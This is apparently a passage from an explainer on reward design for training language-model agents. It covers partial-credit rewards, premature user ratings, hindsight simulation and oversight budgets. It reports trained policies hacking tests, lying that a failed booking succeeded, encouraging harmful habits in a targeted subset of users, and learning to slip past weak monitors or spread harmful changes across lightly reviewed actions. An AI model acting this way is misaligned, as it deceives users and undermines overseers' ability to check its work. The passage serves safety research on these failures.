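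Judging outcomes has an advantage when the outcome is easy to check and hard to tamper with, such as whether a booking exists. The advantage disappears when the agent helps produce the evidence for its own success, as it did when it wrote the tests for its own code.

### Partial credit for the same result

A developer can also score an outcome in more detail without judging any steps. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, tried this in a coding setting where a program could cheat by replacing the function that tested it. They trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, with GRPO. One version of the reward required passing every test, and the other increased with the share of tests passed.

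Partial credit delayed hacking slightly, but the delay wasn't statistically significant. Policies trained with partial credit found their first hack at about the same time as those trained without it, but took a little longer to start hacking regularly. By the end of training, the hacking rates hardly differed, and partial credit led to slightly better performance.

Wong and colleagues attribute the delay to the advantages of the first 50 hacks, which were lower on average with partial credit. Suppose one of four responses hacks the tests and the other three honestly pass 90%, 50% and 10% of them.

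| Reward | Hack | Honest responses | Hack's advantage under GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tests or nothing | 1 | 0, 0, 0 | +1.73 |
| Share of tests passed | 1 | 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 | +1.05 |

Partial credit makes the hack stand out less, but the hack still scores highest because it passes every test. The policy can exploit the loophole with or without partial credit, so it makes sense that the final hacking rates were similar.

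Partial credit also failed in its own way in two runs, one of which had no loophole to exploit. Responses grew until they hit the length limit and stopped solving the problems. Wong and colleagues think that on some problems a long, broken response got a higher advantage than a partly correct one.

These experiments changed how detailed the score was, whereas MONA's changed how many of an agent's steps each reward could reinforce. GRPO still gave every token in a response the same advantage, and the tests checked only the finished program. The small effect of partial credit is therefore not evidence against judging an agent's methods.

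### Ratings that come too early

A scored unit can also end too early, as when a user rates a reply before finding out whether the advice was any good. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what a policy learns from such ratings in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter chat model with safety training. Language models played the users and gave each reply a thumbs up or thumbs down. The researchers trained the policy on these ratings, collected new conversations and repeated the process.

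| Setting | Starting prompts | Conversation length | What the policy learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | 76,800 | 1 | To encourage harmful habits |
| Help with a booking | 12,800 | 2 | To hide that a booking had failed |
| Advice about a risky action | 25,600 | 2 | To leave out the drawbacks |
| Political questions | 12,800 | 1 | To agree with extreme views |

In the booking task, the tool always returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to rate the policy badly when it admitted the problem, so it learned to say the booking had worked. Sometimes it questioned whether the user should make the trip. Users would have penalized the lie if they had rated the policy at the airport, but they gave their ratings before they could find out.

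The harmful behaviour appeared after only a few rounds of training. In the therapy setting, it appeared even when only 2% of users would reward it. The policy learned to recognise those users from details about them and behaved normally with everyone else, so a developer who checked a random sample of conversations could easily miss it. Using a language model to filter bad conversations out of the training data helped somewhat, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

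Scoring a longer unit, with the rating given later, can also reward a policy for changing the person who rates it. In the advice setting, users who took the risky action had a good experience at first and gave higher ratings afterwards, so the policy gained by persuading them to take it. Williams and colleagues call this set-up unrealistic.

*RLHS* (2025), short for Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, has raters judge the policy's advice after seeing a simulation of what might follow from it. The aim is to give them hindsight without the wait for real outcomes. In the booking example, a rater could see the user arrive without a ticket. In simulations of three consultancy tasks and in experiments with people, training this way made the policy significantly more useful than training on immediate feedback did, while users remained satisfied. According to the paper, a simple simulation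 may not capture consequences that unfold over many stages.

Farquhar and colleagues object to using this approach for future systems. They would rather have overseers forecast results than see them, and address flattery and other single-step hacks by other means. They cite the loan experiment, in which basing approval on a simulated decision brought the hack back.

The disagreement depends partly on what the simulated result measures. In the booking example, the user cares about having a ticket, so seeing that it is missing exposes the lie. In the loan experiment, the reward measured how accurate the decisions were, and hidden nationality made them more accurate, so a rater who saw only that result would reward the hack. Hindsight can also fail when the policy learns to influence the simulation, as it learned to influence the frozen model.

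### The oversight budget

Judging more units takes more time, or leaves less time for each. Suppose an overseer has 20 minutes for a trajectory of 200 actions.

| Scored unit | Judgements | Time for each |
|---|---|---|
| Whole trajectory | 1 | 20 minutes |
| Stretch of 20 actions | 10 | 2 minutes |
| Single action | 200 | 6 seconds |

Six seconds may be enough to approve opening a file, but not to work out what a change to a large program will do. More judgements also mean more chances of a mistake. If the overseer judges each action in a 200-action trajectory and gets 1% wrong at random, there is an 87% chance of at least one mistake. If the overseer judges stretches of 20 actions instead, that chance falls to 26%, even with a higher error rate of 3% per stretch.

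Under MONA, a wrong judgement affects the credit for one step, whereas a wrong score for the whole trajectory can affect the credit for all 200 actions. A rater's consistent blind spots do more harm than random mistakes, and rushing probably makes those blind spots worse.

AI judges make more checks practical, but the checks can still take a lot of computation. The commenter who worried about useless agents imagined a 10,000-token debate about every action of about 10 tokens, which is 1,000 tokens of judging for every token the agent wrote. The reply was to use much larger steps of perhaps 100 actions each. The same debate would then take 10 tokens for each of the agent's, but the overseer would have to understand 100 actions at once, and a hack could more easily fit inside one step.

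Another reply proposed that a person should choose between two next steps while AI debaters point out problems with them. The person would mark down any leap they couldn't follow, even if it was correct. This would favour reasoning that people can check, but the agent would need more steps to make progress, and each step would use more of the budget. The reply also conceded that a very long record could confuse a person too much for them to give useful feedback.

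Liu and colleagues suggest starting with checks that take few resources and using more demanding ones where necessary, but during training the policy can learn what gets past the first checks. Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive.

An overseer could instead spend more time on actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting a backup, than on actions like reading a file. With ordinary RL, the policy could then gain by spreading a harmful change over many small actions that each get little review. MONA removes this incentive because none of those actions receives a share of the final reward.
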